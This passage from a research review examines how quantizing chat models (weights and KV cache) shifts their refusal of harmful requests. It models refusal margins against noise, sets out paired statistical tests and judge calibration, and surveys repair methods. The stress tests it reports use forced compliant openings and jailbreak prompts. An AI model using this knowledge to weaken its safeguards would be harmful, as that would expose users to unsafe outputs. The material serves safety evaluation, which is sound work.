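A smooth overall loss can also hide a faster change in one ability. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) compares the log-probabilities that a model gives to grammatical and ungrammatical versions of a sentence. For most kinds of grammar, the difference between the two, which is a continuous measure, rose during the same stretch of training as accuracy, while the training loss declined smoothly throughout. Perplexity is a similar overall average, so an operator who watches it could miss such a change.

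In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in which each side is partly right. They trained small models on addition from hundreds of random starting points and found that, at many sizes, the models split into those that had learned to handle longer numbers and those that had not. The share of successful models grew gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one model per size could see a sudden jump. The two groups remained distinct under a continuous error score. The researchers found the same split when they reset the last attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B in 80 random ways and retrained it on a mixture with 10% MMLU questions.

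Although the odds of success changed gradually, the first successful models appeared abruptly, at three layers or two attention heads per layer. No model below that size succeeded. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal mechanisms, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers don't yet know which of the remaining jumps reflect a change of mechanism.

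The result from Zhao and colleagues raises a concern about sample size in compression studies. Most series contain only one build at each setting, and a different quantizer or calibration text could have given a different outcome at that setting.

### A large change without a threshold

The best test of whether rounding damages refusal gradually comes from *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, a November 2026 study by Ege Kaya of the University of British Columbia. Kaya asked whether the particular errors made by 4-bit rounding change refusal, or whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. The study covers Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, and Kaya fixed the main tests in advance.

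In the forced-start setting, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to each of 562 harmful requests, and the model continued from there. In the free-start setting, the model received 400 jailbreak prompts and generated the whole reply. The original and compressed versions received the same prompts, so the statistical test could exclude prompts on which both behaved alike and compare the number that changed from safe to unsafe with the number that changed from unsafe to safe.

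Kaya also ran an 8-bit build of each model as a control. These builds predicted harmless text almost exactly as well as the originals, yet the judge's label changed on 3 to 10% of forced-start prompts. The changes largely cancelled out, and no rate moved by more than 1.2 points. A changed label on a single prompt is therefore weak evidence that quantization has affected safety. Two randomly sampled runs of the original Qwen2.5-3B disagreed on 15.1% of prompts, while a run of the original and a run of the 4-bit build disagreed on 18.1%.

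At 4 bits, two rates shifted in opposite directions. After a forced start, Qwen2.5-3B continued harmful replies 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0% before compression. In the free start, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreaks, down from 45.0%. There were 54 prompts where only the original Llama complied and 13 where only the 4-bit build did. Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either setting.

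Llama also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it did not become better at recognising harm. The size of the Qwen shift is uncertain, but it was towards harm in both the judge's scores and Kaya's own blind labels. In the labels, it was 19.4 points, with an interval from 6 to 33. This differs from the judge's estimate mainly because the two methods treated replies cut off at 128 tokens differently.

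To separate the pattern of the rounding error from its size, Kaya took the error E, the rounded weights minus the original weights W, and built models with weights

W + a · E

Setting a = 1 reproduces the 4-bit model, and setting a = −1 reverses the sign of every error. Six more builds had errors of the same size in a different pattern. Three shuffled the real errors within groups of 64 weights, and three replaced them with Gaussian noise. The loss columns show the average fall in log-probability per token on harmless replies.

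| Error added | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful continuations | Qwen loss, nats | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak compliance | Llama loss, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed (a = −1) | −3.0 points | 0.131 | +3.7 points | 0.061 |
| Half (a = ½) | +2.7 | 0.033 | −5.8 | 0.005 |
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | 0.144 | −10.3 | 0.038 |
| Double (a = 2) | +10.7 | 0.855 | −17.8 | 0.224 |
| Average of six random patterns | +0.4 | 0.164 | −1.1 | 0.066 |

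Random errors had an average effect close to zero, while the real 4-bit error shifted each model in a consistent direction. Reversing that error reversed the direction of the estimated shift. Neither reversed build on its own differed significantly from the original, but both differed clearly from the real 4-bit build. The effect grew almost in proportion to the error. In Llama, half the error produced a little over half the full shift, and double the error produced 1.7 times the full shift. A threshold would have left the build with half the error nearly unchanged.

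Llama's half-strength build is also the clearest case of a proxy missing a change that has no threshold. Its perplexity barely moved, and the table suggests why. Reversing the error reverses the shift in behaviour but still lowers likelihood, so likelihood must be near its peak when the error is zero. Near a peak, the loss grows roughly with the square of the error, as KL divergence does. Halving the error cut the likelihood loss to about a quarter in Qwen and an eighth in Llama, but only about halved the shift in behaviour. As the error gets smaller, the likelihood loss therefore shrinks faster than the change in refusal, which makes it a weaker warning.

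The random builds are only a rough control. Llama's results on individual builds ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points, and the three shuffled builds averaged −4.8, nearly half the real shift. Still, the pattern of the error clearly matters, because other 4-bit quantizers gave different results. AWQ reproduced Qwen's shift (+4.8 points) but not Llama's (+1.0), and llama.cpp's Q4_K_M did not shift either model significantly.

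This makes ordinary bit-width series harder to interpret, because moving from 4 bits to 3 changes the pattern of the errors as well as their size. A jump between two builds may come from the new pattern rather than from crossing a critical amount of noise. Kaya's scaled builds avoid this problem, but they stop at twice the 4-bit error, about what one expects from 3-bit rounding. This is well short of 2-bit rounding, where the step is five times the 4-bit step. The study also rounded weights, not the cache, so its nearly straight line doesn't rule out a collapse like Gemma-2's.

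### What noise would have done to Gemma-2

To see how much of Gemma's jump from 0.8% to 91.8% noise could explain, take the margin model with centred Gaussian noise and suppose that every refusal has the same margin m. Let the noise scale be σ₃ at 3 bits and σ₂ at 2 bits. The 3-bit result gives

Φ(−m / σ₃) = 0.008, so m / σ₃ = 2.41

For a fixed range R, the rounding step grows from R/7 to R/3. If the noise grows with it, σ₂ = (7/3) · σ₃, and

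m / σ₂ = 2.41 · (3/7) = 1.03

Φ(−1.03) = 0.15

The model predicts a loss of about 15%, a sixth of the measured one. Most of its assumptions make this figure generous:

- If the margins varied, the prediction would fall. Suppose half the refusals never flipped at 3 bits and the other half flipped 1.6% of the time. The average would still be 0.8%, but the predicted loss at 2 bits would be 9%.
- The 0.8% rests on four flipped requests, and the true rate could be as high as 2%. Starting from 2%, the prediction is 19%.
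- The noise may have grown by less than 7/3. On the study's own prompts, the mean squared error of Gemma's cache rose from 0.367 to 0.818, so the typical error grew only 1.5 times. With that figure, the prediction is 5%. (The error along the directions that matter for refusal could have grown faster.)

A different bell curve would not help, because the 50% limit holds for any noise that is symmetric about zero.

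The same calculation fails for all six models whose refusals were nearly intact at one precision and at least half gone at the next.

| Model | Bits | Lost before | Most that noise predicts | Lost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 4 to 3 | 3.7% | 20% | 51.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3 to 2 | 0.8% | 15% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 to 2 | 1.7% | 18% | 58.1% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3 to 2 | 1.2% | 17% | 50.0% |
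| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 to 2 | 1.2% | 17% | 98.4% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 3 to 2 | 2.4% | 20% | 87.2% |

Yi-1.5-9B's slower decline fits the model better. Its losses rose from 5.4% at 4 bits to 20.1% at 3 bits, just under the predicted maximum of 23%.

Gemma's collapse shows up in a continuous measure as well as in the yes-or-no label. The logarithm of perplexity rose above its 16-bit value by 0.015 at 4 bits, 0.42 at 3 bits and 5.8 at 2 bits. That rise grew 27-fold from 4 bits to 3, and 14-fold from 3 bits to 2. If the errors had been small and independent, it would have grown with the square of the rounding step, or about fivefold each time. Something else was therefore already affecting text prediction at 3 bits, before refusals failed.

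### Drift or breakdown?

A steady drift towards compliance could produce a jump like Gemma's without any break in the model. In Khan and Tiwari's small decision model, the downward offset in the margins nearly tripled between 4 and 3 bits. Suppose Gemma's offset triples with each bit removed and the noise grows with the rounding step. In units of the 3-bit noise, a starting margin of 5.24 then gives these results:

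| Bits | Offset | Margin left | Noise | Predicted loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.94 | 4.30 | 0.47 | 0% | 0.2% |
| 3 | −2.83 | 2.41 | 1.00 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 2 | −8.49 | −3.25 | 2.33 | 91.8% | 91.8% |

The example shows only that drift is enough to produce a threshold, since the margin and offset were chosen to match the last two rows. The refusal rate in the example has a real threshold, even though the underlying quantity changes smoothly. By 3 bits, more than half the original margin is gone, but the refusal rate has barely changed.

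Direct evidence of drift is mixed. Margins fell under the 4-bit attention in *HiFA4*, but *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* finds no preferred direction at 4 bits. In Kaya's experiments, the direction of drift depended on the model and the quantizer. At 2 bits, however, all eleven models in the cache study became much less likely to refuse AdvBench requests. If the direction were arbitrary at 2 bits too, some of them should have become more likely to refuse.

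The models' responses to harmless requests are even harder to explain by drift. A shift towards compliance should make a model refuse fewer of these requests, but at 2 bits all eleven models refused more of XSTest's safe prompts, with refusal rates between 48% and 99%. Gemma refused 48% of the safe prompts and at most 19% of the unsafe ones. The judge counted garbled text as refusal, which may explain part of the rise on safe prompts but can't explain the fall on harmful ones. Human labellers followed the same rule and still put Gemma's loss on AdvBench requests at 92.0%.

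This pattern suggests that the models could no longer tell the two kinds of request apart, which fits a breakdown of computation better than a drift. However, Zhou and colleagues studied such breakdowns only for factual recall in models with rounded weights. Nobody has applied their tests to a chat model that stopped refusing requests because its cache was stored at low precision.

Rounding itself could cause a sudden loss. If the channels that carry refusal have similar ranges and share a rounding step with one large outlier, most of their information can vanish over a narrow range of step sizes. Sharing steps differently should then prevent the collapse, even if the total error hardly changes. The KIVI results come close to showing this. At 2 bits, KIVI preserved nearly all of Gemma's refusals, although the typical error in the cache was only 9% smaller than with simple rounding. Gemma's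 threshold therefore depends on where the error falls and isn't a fixed amount of total error.

### Measurements that would separate the explanations

Researchers can easily vary compression error in smaller increments. A quantizer can use five, six or seven levels, which gives step sizes of R/4, R/5 and R/6, between those of the 2-bit and 3-bit settings. An operator could run these formats. A researcher could also add the error from a 2-bit cache at 5%, 10%, 15% and so on of its full strength, as Kaya did with weights. This keeps the error pattern roughly fixed while its size changes.

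At each level, the researcher would record a continuous margin for the same harmful and harmless requests, such as the log-probability of a refusing opening minus that of a compliant one. The first token alone would not be enough for every model, because Mistral-7B's changed replies left the original path at the eighth token on average. Sampling many replies per request would give a second estimate, the probability of refusal. The explanations predict different results:

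| Explanation | Margins on harmful requests | Margins on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Centred noise | Average stays level while the spread grows | The same |
| Drift | Average slides steadily past zero | Slide in the same direction |
| Breakdown | Average holds, then falls within a narrow range | Become hard to distinguish from the harmful ones |

Khan and Tiwari have already made a similar measurement on their decision model. A straight line fitted to half the questions predicted the flip rate on the other half to within 1.3 points at every precision from 8 bits down to 3, with no sign of a break. They stopped at 3 bits, where most of the chat models' refusals were still intact.

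Each noise level would also need several builds because Kaya's random patterns differed so much from one another. For small models, this would require only modest computing resources. Kaya's logged runs took about 108 hours on one Apple computer with 16 GB of memory.

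## How can the safety of a reduced model be predicted and checked?

Operators have to choose a compressed model before researchers have settled why some models stop refusing harmful requests at a particular compression setting. If refusal fails below some threshold of precision, good test results above that threshold are weak evidence of how the model will behave below it.

### What a perfect score rules out

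Suppose a build refuses all 500 harmful requests in a test. If it really fails on a share p of such requests, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^500. This drops to 5% at p = 0.6%, so the tester can rule out higher failure rates with 95% confidence. (For zero failures in n prompts, the limit is about 3/n.)

The limit applies only to that build and to requests like those in the test. In the margin model, if all the margins are equal, a failure rate of 0.6% means they are about 2.5 times the noise. Going from 4 bits to 3 makes the rounding step 15/7 times larger. If the noise grows by the same factor, the margins fall to 1.2 times the noise, and 12% of refusals flip. The same perfect score could also come from margins so wide that no refusals flip at 3 bits. The 12% figure assumes centred noise, but in Xu and colleagues' cache tests, Gemma-2-9B lost far more than centred noise allows.

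### Two models that part at 4 bits

Two hypothetical chat models, A and B, each refuse all 500 requests at 16 bits. Every refusal has a margin of 2 in model A and 6 in model B. The noise scales in the table come from Khan and Tiwari's measurements on their small decision model.

| Bits | Noise scale σ | Refusals lost by A | Refusals lost by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
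| 5 | 0.74 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.30 | 31 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.47 | 105 | 4 |

Counting refusals at 8 and 6 bits gives both models the same perfect score, but at 4 bits A has lost 6% of its refusals and B has lost none.

A tester who records margins can tell the models apart much earlier. No refusal flips in the 6-bit build, but the tester still gets 500 changes in margin, enough to estimate σ to within about 3%. The rounding step grows 4.2 times from 6 bits to 4, so the tester would expect σ to rise from 0.43 to about 1.8. The formula then predicts a loss of 13% for A and 0.05% for B. The prediction for A is twice the true loss because the noise in this example only triples, but it correctly identifies A as the model at risk.

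If a chat model's serving program doesn't return the scores needed to calculate margins, the tester can sample 20 responses to each request instead. A request that the model refuses 15 times out of 20 is closer to the boundary than one it refuses every time.

*HiFA4* found narrower margins on questions the model still answered correctly, which is some evidence that margins shrink before answers change. Its improved method kept more of the margin and also changed fewer answers.

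### Where the forecast fails

Margins are better at identifying which decisions will flip than at predicting how many. In Shewale and colleagues' reward models, a decision that flipped had a smaller margin than one that did not in about 93% of comparisons. But a flip rate measured on a sample predicted the flip rate on new pairs from the same benchmark better than the Gaussian formula did.

The formula can also underestimate the risk. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* summarises work by Razan and Shivam (2026), who compared how random weight noise and real 4-bit error affect first-token refusal margins. The refusals with the smallest margins in the original model broke first, as the margin model predicts, but more of them broke than expected from random noise.

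An offset that appears only at low precision causes a similar error. Khan and Tiwari's fitted line had almost no offset at 6 bits (+0.04) but an offset of −0.43 at 4 bits. Applying the 4-bit line to model A raises its 4-bit loss from 6% to 11%, and the tester could not have foreseen this from the 6-bit margins.

Uncertainty about the first token did not identify the dangerous builds in Kadadekar's audit, and it is not a substitute for the margin. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 146* found that AWQ raised this uncertainty and GPTQ lowered it, yet both methods produced builds that had lost many refusals. One likely reason is that uncertainty about wording counts as much as uncertainty about whether to refuse. A model that gives similar probabilities to "Sorry" and "I can't" has an uncertain first token but may be very unlikely to comply.

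A forecast also applies to only one quantization method, since two 4-bit methods can change the same model in different ways. Forecasts and quicker screens, such as Per-Channel Reduction for caches or Kadadekar's index of refusal wording, can therefore help an operator decide which builds to test first, but they can't replace testing.

### A paired comparison

The test should give the original and the reduced model the same prompts, then count the prompts on which only the original gives a harmful reply and those on which only the reduced model does. If compression had no net effect, each of these prompts would be equally likely to fall in either group. The exact McNemar test gives the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

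For Qwen2.5-3B with a forced compliant opening, Kaya found b = 33 and c = 68 on 562 prompts. The shift is (68 − 33)/562, or 6.2 points, and a fair coin would split 101 tosses that unevenly less than once in a thousand tries. The standard error of the shift is

√( b + c − (c − b)²/n ) / n

which is 1.8 points here. Two separate sets of 562 prompts would have given a standard error of 2.4 points, so pairing saves almost half the prompts.

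A result that isn't statistically significant does not show that a build is safe, because a small test can miss a real loss. The operator should decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable and check that the whole uncertainty interval lies within that limit. Kaya used a limit of 5 points in either direction. By the judge's labels, the 4-bit builds of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B met it in the forced-start test, with 90% intervals of −3.0 to +3.0 and −3.6 to +0.4 points. The intervals from the human labels were too wide to confirm this. A 5-point limit may also be far too loose for a deployed assistant.

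The comparison also needs a control, such as Kaya's 8-bit builds, which changed individual labels but barely changed the rates. If a 4-bit build changes as many labels as the 8-bit control and shifts the rate no further, there is little reason to attribute the changes to 4-bit rounding.

But an 8-bit build isn't always a neutral control. In Abbas and colleagues' tests, SmolLM2-1.7B refused about 10 percentage points more often at 8 bits than at 16. Their 8-bit method rounds activations as well as weights, which made the model's replies depend on which other prompts were in the same batch. Shuffling 520 prompts changed 35 of its refusal labels at 8 bits and one at 16 bits. A second control, such as the original model run in a different batch order, would show how many of the label changes come from the test itself.

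### How many prompts are enough?

At a refusal rate of 95%, the standard error with 100 prompts is

√( 0.95 × 0.05 / 100 ) = 2.2 points

so the measured rate can easily be 4 points too high or too low. With 500 prompts the standard error is 1.0 point, and with 2,000 it is 0.5.

For a paired test, the number depends on the churn d and the smallest shift δ that the operator wants to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting that shift at the usual 5% significance level, the operator needs roughly

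n = 7.85 · d / δ²

| Shift to detect | Churn of 5% | Churn of 10% | Churn of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 160 prompts | 310 | 630 |
| 2 points | 980 | 2,000 | 3,900 |
| 1 point | 3,900 | 7,800 | 16,000 |

If compression switches 10% of responses between refusal and compliance, the 520 requests in AdvBench can reliably detect a shift in the refusal rate of about 4 percentage points, but not one of 2. Smaller shifts are easier to detect when the original model refuses nearly everything, because almost every change is then a lost refusal. Six changes in one direction and none in the other, or 1.2% of a 500-prompt test, are enough for significance (p = 0.03).

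One of Kaya's own checks gave a misleading result when run on too few prompts. It tested a build designed to reproduce the 4-bit Qwen model in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. On the first 150 prompts, this build shifted by only 0.7 points, compared with 4.7 for the real 4-bit build, which suggested that the reproduction had failed. On all 562 prompts, it shifted by 4.8 points and the real build by 6.2, a difference within the expected error.

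Picking out the most striking result also exaggerates the effect. On 200 development prompts, the 4-bit Qwen3-4B complied with jailbreaks 10.0 percentage points more often than the original. On 400 new prompts, the increase was 3.8 points and no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Compressed Llama-3.2-3B complied less often than its original, and that decrease shrank from 14.5 to 10.3 points but remained clear. An operator who tries many builds should therefore test the chosen one on prompts that were not used to choose it.

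### Which prompts to include

A safety test should include forced starts and jailbreak prompts as well as plain harmful requests. In Kaya's study, a test with only forced starts or only jailbreak prompts would have missed one of the two shifts. For an agent, the test should also include requests that come after compaction, even if the program stores its rules outside the summaries.

Testing a reduced model on harmless prompts shows whether a change in its refusals reflects better judgement or just more or less caution. These prompts have to resemble the harmful ones in style. Kaya's 4-bit Llama was more cautious on harmless requests written like jailbreaks, but tests with plain safe requests did not reveal this.

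Over-refusal also has to be measured separately for each model. Across Abbas and colleagues' eight small models, the refusal rate on safe prompts rose only from 18.6% to 19.1% at 4 bits. But it rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Qwen2.5-1.5B barely changed on AdvBench, so testing it only on harmful requests would have shown almost no effect.

### Checking the judge

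An automated judge recognises a share s of real refusals and correctly rejects a share c of other replies. If the true refusal rate is π, the judge reports

measured rate = s·π + (1 − c)·(1 − π)

When s and c are the same for both models, the measured change equals the true change multiplied by s + c − 1. For any judge that is better than chance but not perfect, this factor is between 0 and 1, so the measurement understates a real change but doesn't show a false one. If compression changes how the model words its refusals, however, s and c can differ between the models, and the measurement can show a change where there is none. Suppose both models refuse 95% of requests, and the judge never labels other responses as refusals but detects 90% of the original's refusals and 85% of the reduced model's. The measured refusal rate drops from 85.5% to 80.8%, although the true rate is the same.

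Abbas and colleagues had two people label 100 replies, 90 of them to AdvBench requests. On those 90, their first keyword detector found only a third of the refusals. It missed refusals that used a typographic apostrophe or began after the first 200 characters. They had deliberately included extra replies of these two kinds, and without those extras the detector found 60% of the refusals. A corrected detector found 80% of all the refusals, and WildGuard found 95%.

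Refusals at 4 bits fell by 4.7 points when measured with the corrected detector, 4.2 points with WildGuard, and 3.6 points in an estimate calibrated to the human labels. The last estimate assumes that the judge's errors didn't depend on numerical precision, and the sample was too small to test this.

Hand labelling is most useful for pairs of replies that the judge labelled differently, since these determine the measured shift between the two models. But the judge can also miss changes, so some of the other pairs need hand labels too. For Qwen2.5-3B, Kaya labelled all 101 pairs that the judge had labelled differently, 25 of the 68 pairs in which it had labelled both replies harmful, and 25 of the 393 in which it had labelled neither harmful. The replies appeared in random order, with nothing to show which model had written them.

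Each labelled pair from the last group represents about 16 prompts. If only one model's reply is harmful in one of these pairs, the estimated shift moves by 2.8 points. This is a large part of why Kaya's human estimate was so uncertain. Labelling 100 pairs from that group instead of 25 would reduce the effect of each pair to 0.7 points.

Safety tests also need a token limit high enough for replies to finish. Kaya's judge and the human labels disagreed on 28% of replies cut off at the 128-token limit, compared with 13% of those that ended earlier. Many of the cut-off replies opened like a refusal and had only just begun to comply.

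### The software around the model

When the original model runs in one program and the compressed model in another, differences in their output reflect both the compression and the change of program. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* measures these effects separately for two of Cloudflare's decision models, which choose one answer from a fixed list. The table gives the share of 2,400 decisions that changed.

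| What changed | 9-billion-parameter model | 27-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp | 0% | 0% |
| Restart of vLLM, depending on format | 0–0.83% | 0–0.92% |
| Serving program, both at 16 bits | 0.25–0.33% | 0.54–0.67% |
| Batch size, from 1 to 8 | 0.33% | 0.62% |
| Low-level routine for some layers | 0.42% | 0.58% |
| Quantization to 8 bits | 0.88–2.12% | 1.04–1.62% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 5.79% | 3.50–5.67% |

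Quantization to 4 bits clearly causes more change than any other source. The smallest effects of 8-bit quantization are hard to distinguish from the effects of restarting the 4-bit model in vLLM. Changes caused by the low-level routine are especially easy to miss, because one library selected the routine based on the installed software packages and did not report which one it used.

These models make a single choice for each question, but a chat model makes hundreds in a row, and an early difference can change everything that follows. Patodiya (2026), cited by Blagojevich and Sunderland, found that reusing stored computation from earlier prompts made repeated runs diverge in 37% of agent sessions at 16 bits and 83% at 4 bits. Without this reuse, repeated runs were identical.

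An operator should therefore test the original and reduced models in the program that will serve users, with the same versions, batch settings, cache format and sampling temperature. If the original is too large for the serving machine, running it in the same program on another machine still removes one difference between the tests. Repeating the tests after several restarts shows whether results from one instance apply to the next.

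### Repairing a build or preparing the model

If a build fails, the easiest remedy is to try another, such as an 8-bit build. Using slightly more bits within a 4-bit format did not reliably help in Kaya's tests. Qwen2.5-3B's 6.2-point shift shrank to 4.1 points with smaller groups of weights, but rose to 8.0 points with a mixture of 4-bit and 6-bit weights.

Training a model further during quantization does not by itself keep it safe. *Q-resafe* tested LLM-QAT, a method that trains a model to adapt to low precision. Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 0.3% of harmful requests before LLM-QAT and 16.9% afterwards at 4 bits, even though the training examples were harmless. With harmful examples, compliance exceeded 70%. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general usefulness, rose from 6.65 to 6.71.

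*Q-resafe* also reports 42.4% compliance after AWQ, but that test used a high sampling temperature, at which the 16-bit model already complied 29.8% of the time. Rounding therefore raised compliance by 12.6 percentage points.

*Q-resafe* proposes repairing a quantized model's safety by using the original model as a guide to safe answers. The method uses those answers to build pairs of better and worse replies, trains the quantized model on these pairs with direct preference optimization, and changes only the weights that matter most for safety. The paper reports that this brings safety back in line with the original model while preserving usefulness.

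The adjustment that Wee and colleagues make before quantization minimises

loss = KL(safety-trained ‖ compressed) − 0.75 · KL(pre-trained ‖ compressed)

The first term covers only the 500 tokens to which the safety-trained model assigns the highest probabilities, and the second covers only the 500 on which the safety-trained and pre-trained models differ most. The extra step adds only about four minutes for a seven-billion-parameter model, raising the total from 22 minutes to about 26.

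The gain of 2.6 points on Llama 3.1 8B was the largest of the three in the main comparison. The SafetyBench score was only 0.8 points higher than with the best ordinary 4-bit method on Llama 2 7B, and 0.3 points higher on Qwen2-7B. Wee and colleagues appear to have chosen the weight of 0.75 using Llama 3.1's scores on the same benchmark. Those scores varied between 58.1 and 60.1 for weights from 0.1 to 1.0, with no clear trend, so gains below a point could be chance. SafetyBench also tests knowledge of safety more than refusal.

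A developer can also prepare a model for compression in advance. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, gave Llama-3-8B 100 steps of ordinary safety training and then a short refinement. Each refinement step adds a small random change βv to the weights θ, subtracts the same change, and compares the loss f in the two cases:

estimated gradient = [ f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv) ] / (2β) · v

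Following this estimate leads towards weights whose neighbours are also safe, so a disturbance does less damage. The refinement changes only the layers where a disturbance weakens safety most. The table shows the share of HarmBench requests that received a reply the classifier Llama Guard judged unsafe.

| Llama-3-8B | Uncompressed | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights and activations | Random weight noise |
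|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.3% | 18.3% | 37.0% | 22.3% |
| After safety training | 5.7% | 8.3% | 25.0% | 10.7% |
| After refinement | 5.7% | 7.3% | 17.7% | 9.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from the ordinary safety training. The refinement helps most when activations are also in 4 bits, and it adds only 13% to the training time. Even then, the compressed model gives unsafe replies three times as often as the uncompressed one. The safety tests contained only harmful requests, so some of the improvement may come from the model refusing more requests of every kind.

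Robustness to random noise also doesn't guarantee robustness to rounding. Random noise raised the original model's perplexity from 8.3 to 20.8, while 4-bit weights and activations raised it only to 13.9, yet the noise produced fewer unsafe replies. Liu and colleagues account for this by including each layer's response to quantization when they choose which layers to refine. Their tests, like the others here, cover particular models and quantizers, and repairing a model changes its weights and margins. The operator therefore has to repeat the paired comparison on the exact build to be deployed, using prompts left out of the repair's training data.
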